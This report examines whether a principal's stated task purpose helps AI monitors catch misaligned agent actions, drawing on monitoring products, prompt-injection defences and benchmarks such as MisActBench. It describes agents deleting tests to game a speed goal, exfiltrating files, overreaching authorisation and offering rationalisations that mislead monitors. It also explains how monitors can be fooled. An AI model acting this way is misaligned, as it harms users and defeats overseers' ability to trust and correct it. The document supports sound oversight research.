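# Explicit task purpose as a reference standard for monitoring AI agents

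## What a stated purpose is and how monitors use it

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Developers increasingly let agents work without a person approving each step, and many of them add a monitor, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. A monitor judges actions by comparing them with a reference standard. This standard may be a list of forbidden actions, the wording of the request, or the stated purpose of the task, meaning what the principal (the person or organisation that set the task) says the task is for. Whether a purpose in plain words makes a good reference standard is an open question. It might help a monitor notice actions that serve some other end, or it might make those actions seem justified.

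Suppose a software team has a test suite, the automated checks engineers run on a program before releasing it, that takes three hours to run. An engineer tells an agent to shorten the suite's running time "so that engineers can release daily". The first part is an instruction, and the quoted part is the stated purpose. The agent might speed the tests up, for example by running several at once, or it might delete the slowest ones. It might also copy a settings file to a server outside the company while working on the task.

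### The agent's loop, and where a reviewer can stand

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model sends it the user's request as text. The model may first write out its reasoning (its chain of thought), and then it outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a closing message to the user instead of calling another tool.

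Bolin points out that the main product of such a session is often the changed files, and the closing message only signals that the agent has finished. "The suite now runs in twelve minutes" is true whether the agent sped up the tests or removed most of them, so a reviewer has to look at the tool calls to find out which it did.

A reviewer can check a call before it runs or after the session has moved on. Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*, part of the manual for a monitoring product called Watcher, calls for blocking review of any single action that could do irreversible harm, and trailing review of patterns that emerge over many steps, such as ignored instructions or a task that keeps growing. Blocking review pauses the agent, so it has only seconds to judge one call. Trailing review has more time and the whole record, but it cannot stop anything. Only blocking review helps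 with the settings file, because nobody can get the file back. Deleted tests can usually be recovered from the project's history, and an agent that deletes forty of them one at a time, each with a sensible-sounding note, is probably easier to catch from the full record than from any one deletion.

People do this work too. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that some AI companies have monitors read the transcripts of their internal agents after the fact and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers, who decide what to do about them. Ordinary users do the same job with less support. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes its writer's experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When it asked for permission to run a command, the writer often could not tell what the agent was trying to do, or why. The requests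 soon became annoying, and the writer gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

The same writer prefers to limit what an agent can reach, so that individual actions need less review. This works well against part of the test-suite problem, because an agent without network access cannot send a file anywhere, whatever the purpose of its task. It does little to stop the agent from deleting tests, because the agent needs to edit tests to do its job.

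### What a reviewer can read

A reviewer may have some or all of the following in front of it.

| Material | Who writes it | In the test-suite case |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's messages | The principal | The instruction, and "so that engineers can release daily" |
| The actions | The agent, as commands that the computer then carries out | The command that deletes a test or sends a file out |
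| The tool results | Whoever wrote the files, programs and web pages that the agent opens, possibly an attacker | Test timings; the text of a page about speeding up tests |
| The chain of thought | The agent | "This test is slow and looks redundant" |
| A written policy | The developer or the principal's organisation | A rule against sending data to services the user never named |

The middle column is important because only the principal's messages and the policy come from someone whose wishes the agent is supposed to serve. Current products differ in which of these sources their reviewers read. The reviewer in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source guardrail system, reads the agent's reasoning, while the one described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does not.

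### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Suppose the team's agents take 1,000 actions in a week, of which 20 are bad and 980 are acceptable. The monitor flags 15 of the bad actions and misses 5, so its false-negative rate, the share of bad actions it lets through, is 5 out of 20, or 25%. It also flags 49 of the acceptable actions, so its false-positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, 49 of the monitor's 64 flags, about three in four, are false alarms.

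Each rate means little without the other, because a monitor can reach zero false negatives by flagging everything or zero false positives by flagging nothing. Anthropic reports both rates for its own reviewer and observes that they trade off in practice.

Counts from real use seldom give either rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews Codex's riskier actions before they run. The paper gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted part of the machine, and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions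 a careful person would have stopped. There could be only seven denials because Codex rarely attempted bad actions or because the reviewer missed them. Measuring the false-negative rate requires some way of identifying bad actions that doesn't rely on the monitor.

### Purpose, authorisation and justification

Descriptions of monitors tend to speak of the user's "goal" or "intent", and those words run together things that can come apart.

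The stated purpose is the principal's account of what the task is for. Authorisation is what the principal has permitted, which can be much narrower. Microsoft's documentation for Task Adherence, a service that compares an agent's planned tool calls with the user's request, gives an example in which a user asks for a draft email to a client about a missed deadline. The agent writes the email and prepares to send it. Sending it would plausibly serve the user's purpose, but the user asked only for a draft, so the service flags the plan as premature.

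An action that serves the stated purpose but goes beyond what the principal authorised is overreach, which developers usually call overeager behaviour. An action that serves some other end is a diversion. Copying the settings file to an outside server looks like a diversion. Deleting the slow tests is harder to classify from the engineer's one clause. It is overreach if it serves the purpose, since it shortens the running time and removes an obstacle to daily releases, but the engineer never authorised it. One could also argue that engineers want to release *working* software daily, in which case the deletion also defeats the purpose.

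A user's request can also authorise actions that look alarming. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the Codex reviewer approves nominally risky actions when the user has explicitly asked for them, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* likewise allows approval of a high-risk action if the user's authorisation is sufficient. If the engineer had written "delete any test that takes over a minute", the deletions would be authorised, even if they were unwise. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to decide whether the user authorised the action, and not to treat a connection with the user's goal as authorisation. By that standard, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

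The agent's justification is a reason that the agent itself writes in its chain of thought or its messages. Examples include "These tests duplicate others" and Anthropic's hypothetical case of an agent claiming that the user "implicitly approved" an action earlier. A justification may be true, but a reviewer who accepts it as a statement of purpose lets the agent under review write its own reference standard.

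This can happen without anyone intending it. Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, and Anthropic notes that the first agent's instruction appears in the second agent's session where the user's message would normally be. Everything in the instruction therefore looks fully authorised. If the first agent writes "upload the settings file so that we can find the slow tests", a monitor that reads only the second session sees an ordinary purpose clause, even though the principal had no part in writing it.

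Most requests don't state a purpose. In Microsoft's examples, users ask to see their calendar events or ask how much annual leave they have left, and none explains why. A monitor can still catch an agent that responds by clearing the calendar, because the request alone rules that out. But the monitor is comparing the action with an instruction, or with a purpose it has guessed from the instruction, so such results are only indirect evidence about explicit purposes.

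### Where the idea comes from

Armies were writing purposes into orders long before there were AI agents. Training material from Marine Corps University describes commander's intent as a personal expression of an operation's purpose and end state, which lets subordinates use their judgement when they have no orders to follow. In *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 monograph on United States Army doctrine, Patterson finds the practice in the late nineteenth-century German army and in written American doctrine from 1905. It was meant to give subordinates more freedom, because those who knew the object of an order could still attain it when conditions made the order itself unworkable. Yet Patterson also reports that evaluators in his own day used statements of intent as the starting point for praising or blaming subordinates.

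Much of the work on AI agents came to this idea through the security problem of prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, a file or a customer review, so that the agent follows them as if the user had given them. In the test-suite case, a comment in a downloaded file might tell the agent to upload the team's settings "for validation". *The Task Shield* (2024) proposes testing whether each instruction the agent takes up contributes to at least one thing the user asked for, and the planted comment fails that test. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a similar check in Google's browser, where a separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if not. In this setting the agent is being tricked, and the user's own words are valuable because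 the attacker did not write them.

Research on AI control assumes that the agent itself may be working against its overseers. GovAI reports that companies worry about a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) using its access to sabotage their work, including their efforts to understand the risks of AI. If that could happen, the agent's explanations are no more trustworthy than a comment left in a file by a stranger.

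### The two hypotheses

The hope is that a stated purpose will expose actions that do not fit it. A rule has to describe a misdeed in advance, and Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Actions Go Off-Task* that nobody can list all the ways an agent might stray. Some actions break no rule but still do not belong in the task. Ning and colleagues prefer to ask whether an action can be justified as advancing what the user wanted, which is one part of their definition of an aligned action. Few teams would forbid deleting tests, for example, since engineers often delete obsolete ones. But daily releases depend on checks that catch faults, so a monitor told that the goal is daily releases has reason to examine a test suite that runs faster because tests were removed. The outside server is easier to judge, because daily releases do not seem to require it.

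One worry is that a stated purpose can be used to justify almost any action, given a few intermediate steps. Suppose an agent working toward daily releases sends a settings file outside the company. The transfer could be justified on the grounds that an outside service can measure which tests are slow, that the service needs the settings to run them, and that faster tests would make daily releases possible. Each step is plausible. A monitor without that stated purpose might have blocked the transfer simply because the file was going to an unknown address.

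The agent need not be lying when it offers such a chain. It may have settled on the upload first and found the reasons afterwards. In people this is called motivated reasoning, which means working toward a conclusion one already favours and playing down anything that counts against it. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its reviewer because it worries that the agent would talk the reviewer into a bad decision with persuasive rationalisations. Trębacz and colleagues concede that a model which strategically hides its intent could submit a request that looks benign. Both worries are about what the agent writes. Someone who holds the suspicious view has to argue separately that the engineer's own clause, with no commentary from the agent, would mislead a monitor in the same way.

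The hypotheses make opposite predictions about the false-negative rate when a monitor is given the purpose as well as the instruction. On the hopeful view, the monitor should miss fewer bad actions, and on the suspicious view, it should miss more. The false-positive rate is a poorer test because it could fall under either view. Knowing the purpose helps a monitor make sense of odd but acceptable actions, but on the suspicious view it also helps the monitor explain away bad ones. Each view may also be right about different actions, with the same clause making the upload stand out and the deletions look reasonable.

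## What a stated purpose can reveal in principle

A monitor has to infer from an agent's actions, such as a command that opens a file, whether the agent is working on its task, because it cannot observe the agent's aims directly. Probability theory gives a measure of how much a single action should count in that inference and how much a stated purpose adds.

Call an agent diverted if it is serving some end other than its task, and honest if it is not. The likelihood ratio of an action compares how often the two kinds of agent take it:

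*likelihood ratio = probability of the action if the agent is diverted ÷ probability of the action if the agent is honest*

An action with a ratio of 1 is equally common among diverted and honest agents, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of diversion. A ratio of 30 means diverted agents take the action thirty times as often as honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of diversion after the action equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio, so diversion can still be unlikely after an action with a high ratio if diverted agents are rare.

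### One file, two purposes

Suppose an organisation's agents work on projects that each contain a credentials file, which holds passwords and access keys. The purpose of 10% of tasks is to rotate the credentials (replace old keys with new ones), and the purpose of the other 90% is to update the documentation. The figures in this example are invented.

| Purpose | Share of tasks | Honest agents that read the file | Diverted agents that read the file | Likelihood ratio |
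|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate credentials | 10% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Update documentation | 90% | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| Unknown to the monitor | 100% | 9.9% | 36% | 3.6 |

The last row is a weighted average of the other two. It is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 for diverted agents and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099 for honest agents.

If one agent in 1,000 is diverted, then across a million tasks, the 900,000 documentation tasks involve 900 diverted agents and 899,100 honest ones. The file is read by 270 of the diverted agents and 8,991 of the honest ones, so an agent that reads it during a documentation task has about a 3% chance of being diverted (270 out of 9,261). During a rotation task, reading the file leaves the chance at 0.1%. A monitor that doesn't know the task's purpose has to estimate the chance at about 0.4% for every reading, which is too low for documentation tasks and too high for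 rotations.

Knowing the purpose helps a monitor where honest and diverted agents would behave differently, but not where the task itself calls for the action. It also changes which mistakes the monitor makes. A monitor that flags every reading catches 36% of diverted agents and wrongly flags 9.9% of honest ones. A monitor that knows the purpose can flag only the documentation readings, which catches 27% and wrongly flags 0.9%. Its false-negative rate is higher, so anyone looking at that rate alone would conclude that knowing the purpose made the monitor worse. But at the same 0.9% false-alarm rate, the first monitor could flag only one reading in eleven and would catch about 3% of diverted agents.

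If a monitor knew all these probabilities and reasoned correctly, knowing the purpose could not make its decisions worse on average, because it could always ignore the purpose. If real monitors make worse decisions when they know the purpose, they must be reasoning badly or assuming the wrong probabilities. The suspicious hypothesis is therefore a claim about flawed monitors, and only experiments can determine how flawed they are.

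### Diversions that cluster

The calculation assumed that diverted agents are split between the two kinds of task in the same proportions as honest ones. This may be wrong, because an attacker has some choice about where to plant instructions, and an agent with its own aims may be more likely to pursue them in tasks that help disguise them.

Suppose 90% of diverted agents are on rotation tasks. Then 84% of all diverted agents read the file, but flagging reads during documentation tasks, where the task's purpose makes the diversion detectable, catches only 3% of diverted agents instead of 27%. If the clustering were known, it might be sensible to examine every rotation task more closely, but the file read itself would still not distinguish diverted agents from others on those tasks.

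### What vagueness costs

If the principal writes only that the agent should "keep the project in good order", the monitor's ratio stays at 3.6, the same as with no stated purpose, because those words cover both documentation and rotation. Other wordings fall in between, depending on how many of the tasks they cover would need the file.

| Rotations among the tasks that the wording covers | Likelihood ratio of a reading | Chance of diversion after a reading |
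|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.6 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.3 | 0.1% |

Most of the loss comes early. Honest agents very rarely read the file while updating documentation, so when just one task in a hundred is a rotation, rotations already account for nearly half of the times honest agents read it. Slightly loose wording can therefore halve a monitor's evidence.

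Organisations sometimes state purposes loosely. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) quotes a Bank of America policy that allowed employees to access customer information "for business purposes only". Almost anything a bank employee does at work has some business purpose, so the phrase rules out little beyond access for private curiosity or theft.

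A stated purpose can also be too narrow. If an engineer writes "fix the typos in the setup guide" but also wants the guide's list of keys updated, honest agents will open the credentials file more often than the monitor predicts, and the monitor will raise false alarms.

### Purpose and permission

The likelihood ratio concerns only diversion. A reviewer who also wants to catch overreach needs to ask both whether an action serves the purpose and whether the principal authorised it.

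| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Serves the purpose** | Ordinary work: running tests in parallel to shorten a test suite | Overreach: deleting emails when the user asked only for suggestions |
| **Does not serve the purpose** | Diversion within permissions: opening a credentials file the agent may read, during a documentation task | Diversion outside permissions: sending a settings file to a forbidden server |

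The email case comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A user asks her agent which messages in her inbox could be archived or deleted. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some messages. The deleted messages were promotions, and she loses nothing important. If her purpose was a tidier inbox, every deletion served it, and a monitor that checked only whether actions served her purpose would pass them all.

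Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark that scores task completion and compliance with the user's authorisation separately. For each of 286 tasks, they listed what would count as completing it and which actions would be unauthorised, then judged each run against both lists. In one case, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum about an error. The agent exceeds that permission by posting the user's sensitive code there from the user's own account, then completes the task by reporting the correct fix. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. However, completing a task is only a rough stand-in for serving its purpose, and the benchmark does not test for agents that use legitimate permissions for other purposes.

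A permission check alone misses those agents. One could fairly object that they don't exist, because a principal who sets a documentation task authorises the agent to read files only for documentation, so reading the credentials file was never authorised. But a reviewer who applies that standard has to find out why the agent read the file, which turns the permission check into a purpose check. Access controls, the settings that determine which files a program can open, don't check the reason for opening a file.

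English company law separately requires directors to stay within their powers and to use them only for the purposes for which they hold them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Supreme Court rules on the duty of directors to exercise powers* (2015) describes a case in which the court said the second rule concerns "doing acts which are within its scope but done for an improper purpose". The directors of JKX Oil & Gas had a power to impose restrictions on shareholders who failed to answer a disclosure notice. According to UKSC Blog's *New judgment* (2015), they had reasonable grounds for thinking that the shareholders were hiding an agreement, but they used the power to influence a vote. The court called the test "necessarily subjective" because it depends on the directors' state of mind.

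Both checks would still be needed if permissions were better written. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users cannot specify every permission in advance, just as they cannot list every misdeed. Some will therefore grant too much so that the work can proceed, and a purpose check is one way to police how an agent uses the extra permissions.

Some definitions combine both questions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) requires an agent to stay aligned with an authorised objective, and gives the example of a cooking assistant that looks up recipes, checks what is in the kitchen and orders ingredients, all of which serve the meal. If the assistant then makes purchases the user never authorised, the framework counts that as drift from the task. The combined test catches more than either check alone, but a monitor that applies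 it still has to consider both questions, since a better saucepan would help with the meal but the user may not have agreed to pay for one.

### Why fit does not prove the reason

An agent may take an action that fits the purpose without taking it for that purpose, because one action can have many descriptions, as the philosopher Anscombe (1957) observes in *Intention*. A man with a saw may be sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise, all in the same movement. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith.

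Anscombe's best-known case is a man who pumps water into a house's tank, knowing that someone has poisoned the supply. He is moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the tank and poisoning the people inside. If someone challenges him, he might reply that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job of pumping. Anscombe uses the reply to ask whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so.

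An agent that opens a credentials file may be checking which keys the setup guide should mention, collecting the team's passwords, or both. A monitor that looks for a connection between the command and the task's stated purpose will find the first explanation, but that doesn't rule out the second.

An accurate description of an action can also hide what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* traces her interest in action partly to a defence of President Truman on the grounds that he killed nobody at Hiroshima and merely signed a piece of paper. Similarly, "ran a maintenance script" can accurately describe a command that copies every password in the project.

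It is also not enough that the agent had a good reason for the action. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". For example, an agent may need to check the setup guide but open it for another reason.

A formal version of the problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function (a numerical statement of what it is trying to achieve) from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with the same behaviour in a fixed environment. Some of these differ only trivially, such as in scale, but others describe different goals that lead to the same actions.

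### Improbability instead of proof

Tschantz and colleagues worked out what an auditor can still conclude. Their auditor models the choices open to a person, computes which sequences of actions someone planning for the permitted purpose might produce, and compares these with the log. An action counts as redundant if the plan would have reached its goal with that action removed and everything else unchanged. They use this test rather than requiring each action to be necessary because a doctor who must consult one of two equally good specialists needs neither in particular, yet the consultation is still for treatment.

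Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a hospital doctor who owns a private practice that analyses X-rays and sometimes refers patients to it. The hospital allows referrals only for treatment. In nine cases out of ten, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis. If the log shows a referral in one of those cases, the auditor has found a violation, because a doctor planning only for treatment would not have made it. In the tenth case, the referral is medically sensible and the audit is inconclusive, because a doctor who wanted the money could have left the same record. They call this "tenable deniability". They think proving compliance is practically impossible, but that this matters little because in the worst case the doctor is "doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons".

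A defender of stated purposes can argue that a monitor only has to detect actions that an honest agent would be unlikely to take, without proving why the agent acted. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports part of this argument, pointing out that identifying a single reward function is often unnecessary because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome.

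In the credentials example, when agents with a documentation task read the credentials, about 33 are honest for every one that has been diverted. Flagging the reading is therefore worthwhile if a missed theft does more than 33 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the monitor doesn't know the task's purpose, the figure is about 275. Stolen credentials may well do that much more harm than a brief interruption, and a monitor can decide to flag the reading without proving that the particular agent has been diverted.

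A monitor can also combine evidence from several actions. Suppose that, in either kind of task, 20% of the diverted agents that have read the file go on to contact an unfamiliar server, compared with 1% of the honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. After both actions, the chance of diversion is about 38% on a documentation task and 2% on a rotation. During a rotation, reading the file does not help distinguish diverted agents from honest ones, but what an agent does next with the keys may. Comparing separate runs can also help, because some misuse shows up only across runs that share a purpose. For example, suppose an agent that writes reference letters for job applicants is influenced by medical records it should not use. A reviewer could detect this by checking whether the letters change when the records are altered, but no single letter would reveal it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026)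 surveys authorisation systems and finds that each one judges a single run.

The reply is weaker in other cases, because doing the right things for the wrong reasons is reassuring only if any harm would lie in the recorded actions. A sensible referral harms no patient, whatever the doctor's motive. But an agent that reads keys during a rotation may use them in a later session that nobody connects with the first, so its reasons for reading them matter a great deal.

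The probabilities are also uncertain. An organisation can count how often its agents read the file during documentation work, which gives a good estimate for honest agents if diversion is rare. But it has few known diverted agents to count, so the 30% in the example is a guess. If the true figure were 5%, the ratio would be 5.

More worryingly, a monitor may check only whether an action *could* serve the purpose, when the calculation depends on how *often* an honest agent would take it. Most actions could serve the purpose. Even in the example, one honest agent in a hundred opens the file during documentation work, presumably for some reason. A monitor that can produce that reason may pass the action as if honest agents took it all the time. This is how the suspicious hypothesis could come true in practice.

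### Who writes the reason

All of this assumes that the principal wrote the purpose before the agent acted. The calculation changes if the agent supplies the reason afterwards, because it can then choose one that fits what it did.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, show how much that freedom matters. An entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, and an investor wants to predict the sixth. In truth, every company has the same fixed chance of success. An investor who starts with no view of that chance should give the sixth company a 57% probability of success. A persuader then suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Under this false account, the forecast rises to 80%. The observed results have a probability of 8.3% under the false account and 1.7% under the truth, so an investor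 who picks the better-fitting account will pick the wrong one.

The investor's mistake is to ignore that the persuader chose the story after seeing the results. The break could have come at any of four points, and the persuader picked the one that best fit the results. If the investor had given all four equal weight before looking at the record, the results would have a probability of 3.8% under the "something changed" account, and its advantage would shrink from 5 to 1 to a little over 2 to 1. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare this to the problem that leads experimenters to register their hypotheses before collecting data. They also find that people are easier to persuade when they are open to more interpretations. If monitors are at all similar, a vague purpose makes monitoring harder both by weakening the evidence and by leaving the agent more stories to choose from.

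An agent's justification can mislead a monitor in the same way. Suppose that when agents read the credentials file during documentation work, 95% of honest ones and 90% of diverted ones give a plausible reason. Such a reason should lower the monitor's estimate of diversion from 2.9% to 2.8%. But if the agent writes that it was checking whether the keys needed rotating, and the monitor accepts this as the purpose of the task, the monitor will apply the ratio for rotations, which is 1, and put the chance of diversion at 0.1%. The engineer's clause cannot cause this error, because its wording was fixed before anyone knew what the agent would do.

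A justification can still be useful when the monitor can check it. If the agent writes that the setup guide lists the key names, the monitor can open the guide to confirm this. Honest agents can make true claims of this sort more often than diverted agents can, so a claim that passes the check should count as some evidence of honesty, and one that fails should count heavily against the agent.

Asking agents to explain themselves in advance gives less protection than one might expect. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies persuaders who must offer interpretations before they know what the other person will observe. She finds that they can still shift beliefs, especially by offering several interpretations suited to different outcomes. An agent that writes its plan before starting has less room to manoeuvre, but a plan that mentions documentation, security and general maintenance will still give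 it an explanation for reading the credentials file at any point.

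## Benchmarks of detectors that compare actions with the task

Several research groups have built monitors that compare an agent's actions with its task, and have measured how often those monitors are wrong. The most detailed results come from Ning and colleagues, who study computer-use agents. These agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes, so the action a monitor has to judge is often just a click at a pair of coordinates.

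### What makes an action aligned

Under Ning and colleagues' definition, an action is aligned if it meets all three of these conditions:

- The agent takes it in service of the user's instruction, and not because of some other instruction, such as one that an attacker planted on a web page.
- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- A reviewer could reasonably interpret it as contributing to the user's task, directly or indirectly.

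The ban on unauthorised consequences checks authorisation, although the word "undesired" extends it to harm that the user permitted but would not want. The requirement that an action contribute to the task checks purpose. Whether the agent acts in service of the instruction is also a question about purpose, but it is harder to answer because it concerns the agent's reason for acting. In practice, a monitor can answer it only when a competing reason is visible, such as a pop-up that tells the agent to click.

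Under the definition, an action can be slow, exploratory or unsuccessful and still be aligned, as long as it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal. Computer-use agents often open the wrong menu, and a monitor that flagged every such mistake would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

### How Ning and colleagues built MisActBench

The benchmark MisActBench contains 558 trajectories, each a step-by-step record of an agent working on one task. People labelled 2,264 actions in these records, 1,264 as aligned and 1,000 as misaligned.

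| Category of misaligned action | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Following a malicious instruction | 562 | Obeying text that an attacker placed on the screen |
| Harmful unintended behaviour | 210 | Deleting a file that the user still needs |
| Other task-irrelevant behaviour | 228 | Opening an unrelated application |

To collect examples of agents following malicious instructions, Ning and colleagues ran agents from OpenAI and Anthropic on four existing security benchmarks and kept only the runs in which the attack succeeded. These runs also contained 158 misaligned actions that no attacker had caused, but only about a sixth of those actions were harmful. Because harmful accidents are rare, Ning and colleagues created more examples of them.

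In one case, a user writes "I downloaded a video to practice listening" and asks the agent to remove the subtitles and save them as a separate file. An agent did this correctly. A language model then chose "delete file" from a list of 13 kinds of unwanted behaviour and adapted it to the task, so that the agent would delete the original video after extracting the subtitles, as if tidying up. Ning and colleagues had an agent perform the deletion as a separate task, inserted the command into the original run, and replayed the whole run so that later screenshots would reflect the missing file. About 280 of the 438 misaligned actions that involved no attacker come from runs made this way.

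The resulting benchmark contains agents that were tricked or made mistakes, but none that pursue goals of their own. The agent that deleted the video, for example, was following an instruction to delete it and had no reason to disguise its actions. A monitor may therefore be less effective against an agent with its own goals than its MisActBench score suggests.

One annotator removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty space, and three others then independently labelled each remaining action. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance). Most disagreements were about how serious a harm was.

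The instructions to annotators matter more for the question of excuses. Annotators were to prefer the label "aligned" for any action that could plausibly support the user's task, unless it followed a planted instruction or risked harm. Most actions could plausibly support the task, so annotators might well label a diversion aligned if they thought of a plausible reason for it. A monitor that accepted the same reason would then be marked correct. Some of the mistakes that the suspicious hypothesis predicts would therefore count as correct answers, so MisActBench can't fully test that hypothesis.

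### Three ways to use the task

In *The Task Shield*, a language model extracts each instruction from the user's messages and each step the agent proposes, then scores from 0 to 1 how much each step contributes to each instruction. The monitor flags a step that scores 0 for every instruction. When a user asks for a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores highly even though it books nothing. When a user asks the agent to share a budget, searching recent files for it gets a middling score because the file may not be there.

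Comparing actions with the task works best when the user's own words contain the goals. *The Task Shield* also considers a user who writes "Complete my to-do list tasks", where the list contains an electricity bill and some groceries. The user has left the details to the list, so anything on it contributes to the request. A monitor has to decide how far to trust the list, with little guidance from the request.

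*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) introduced InferAct, which has a language model guess an agent's task from its actions, without seeing the user's request. InferAct then uses a second prompt, which includes the real task, to check whether completing the guessed task would complete the real one. In a shopping example, the user wanted 66-by-66-inch blackout shades and the agent had selected custom-sized ones. InferAct detected the mismatch, but the competing methods did not.

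A monitor that guesses what the agent is doing before comparing it with the task should be less likely to use the task to excuse the behaviour, because it has already described that behaviour in its own terms. The results are mixed. On shopping tasks with Llama 3 70B, a version of InferAct that gives yes-or-no verdicts made 82 errors, compared with 177 when the same model judged the agent's work directly against the task. With GPT-4 Turbo, both methods made 117 errors.

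InferAct also checks only whether what the agent seems to be doing satisfies the user's request, not whether it goes beyond that request. An agent that seems to be buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs rightly passes if the user asked for a vanity bench. But an agent that seems to be extracting subtitles and deleting the video also passes if the user asked it to extract subtitles. Taken literally, the test would miss a good deal of overreach.

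Ning and colleagues' own monitor, DeAction, first quickly checks whether an action is clearly a necessary or standard step toward the user's goal. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a longer analysis looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or command does, predicts its outcome, and compares these findings with the user's objective. DeAction reads a running summary of earlier steps but not the agent's chain of thought. When it flags an action, it sends its explanation back to the agent, which can propose a different action.

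### Error rates on the same actions

Ning and colleagues adapted Task Shield and InferAct to work with screenshots and ran all three monitors on MisActBench. The table gives the results with GPT-5.1 Thinking, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Precision is the share of a monitor's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of misaligned actions that it flags. The false-positive rates are calculated from precision, recall and the numbers of aligned and misaligned actions.

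| Monitor | Precision | Recall | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 26.4% | 37% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 29.9% | 44% |
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 23.2% | 7% |

DeAction catches only slightly more misaligned actions than Task Shield, but it flags far fewer acceptable ones. All three monitors compared actions with the same task, so knowing the task is evidently not enough to keep false alarms down.

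The precision figures for the older methods are worse than they look because 44% of the actions in MisActBench are misaligned, so a monitor that flagged every action would have 44% precision and 100% recall. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model, InferAct came close to that, with 48.4% precision and 96.0% recall. It flagged about four in five acceptable actions.

DeAction's precision would also fall in ordinary use, where misaligned actions are much rarer. If one action in a hundred were misaligned and DeAction's error rates stayed the same, only about a tenth of its flags would be correct.

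### Why the older methods flag too much

Ning and colleagues report the over-flagging without isolating its cause, but the detectors' designs suggest some explanations. Task Shield was made for tool calls with readable names, such as one that looks up available rooms. It is much harder to tell what a click at a pair of coordinates contributes to. InferAct was meant to run only before consequential actions, such as pressing "Buy Now", when the agent has usually done enough to reveal what it is working on. On MisActBench it also has to judge ordinary steps. Halfway through a task, an agent may have only opened a few windows, and a guess about its task based on that can easily fail to match the request. InferAct's separate prompt for unfinished work should help, but apparently not enough.

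Fang and colleagues found another cause in their own experiments, where the monitor, GPT-4 Turbo, guessed at wishes the user had never expressed. When an agent correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, as the user had asked, the monitor raised the possibility that the apple had needed slicing first. When the task was to heat a cup in a microwave, it questioned whether there was a drink in the cup. A stated purpose could have settled whether slicing mattered, but the apple request didn't include one.

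DeAction's instructions prevent some of these errors by listing actions that should not count as misaligned, including indirect but necessary steps and attempts to recover from mistakes. Its longer analysis also produces far fewer false positives than its quick check, but it misses more misaligned actions. When each was used alone on a quarter of the benchmark, the quick check had a precision of 70.6%, a recall of 86.7% and a false-positive rate of about 27%, while the longer analysis had a precision of 85.8%, a recall of 75.1% and a false-positive rate of about 9%.

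This could come from a change in the burden of proof. The quick check approves an action only if it is obviously aligned, whereas the longer analysis objects only if it finds evidence of a problem. The longer analysis would therefore miss more bad actions even if its reasoning were sound. Someone who holds the suspicious view could equally take the result as evidence that longer reasoning leads monitors to justify bad actions.

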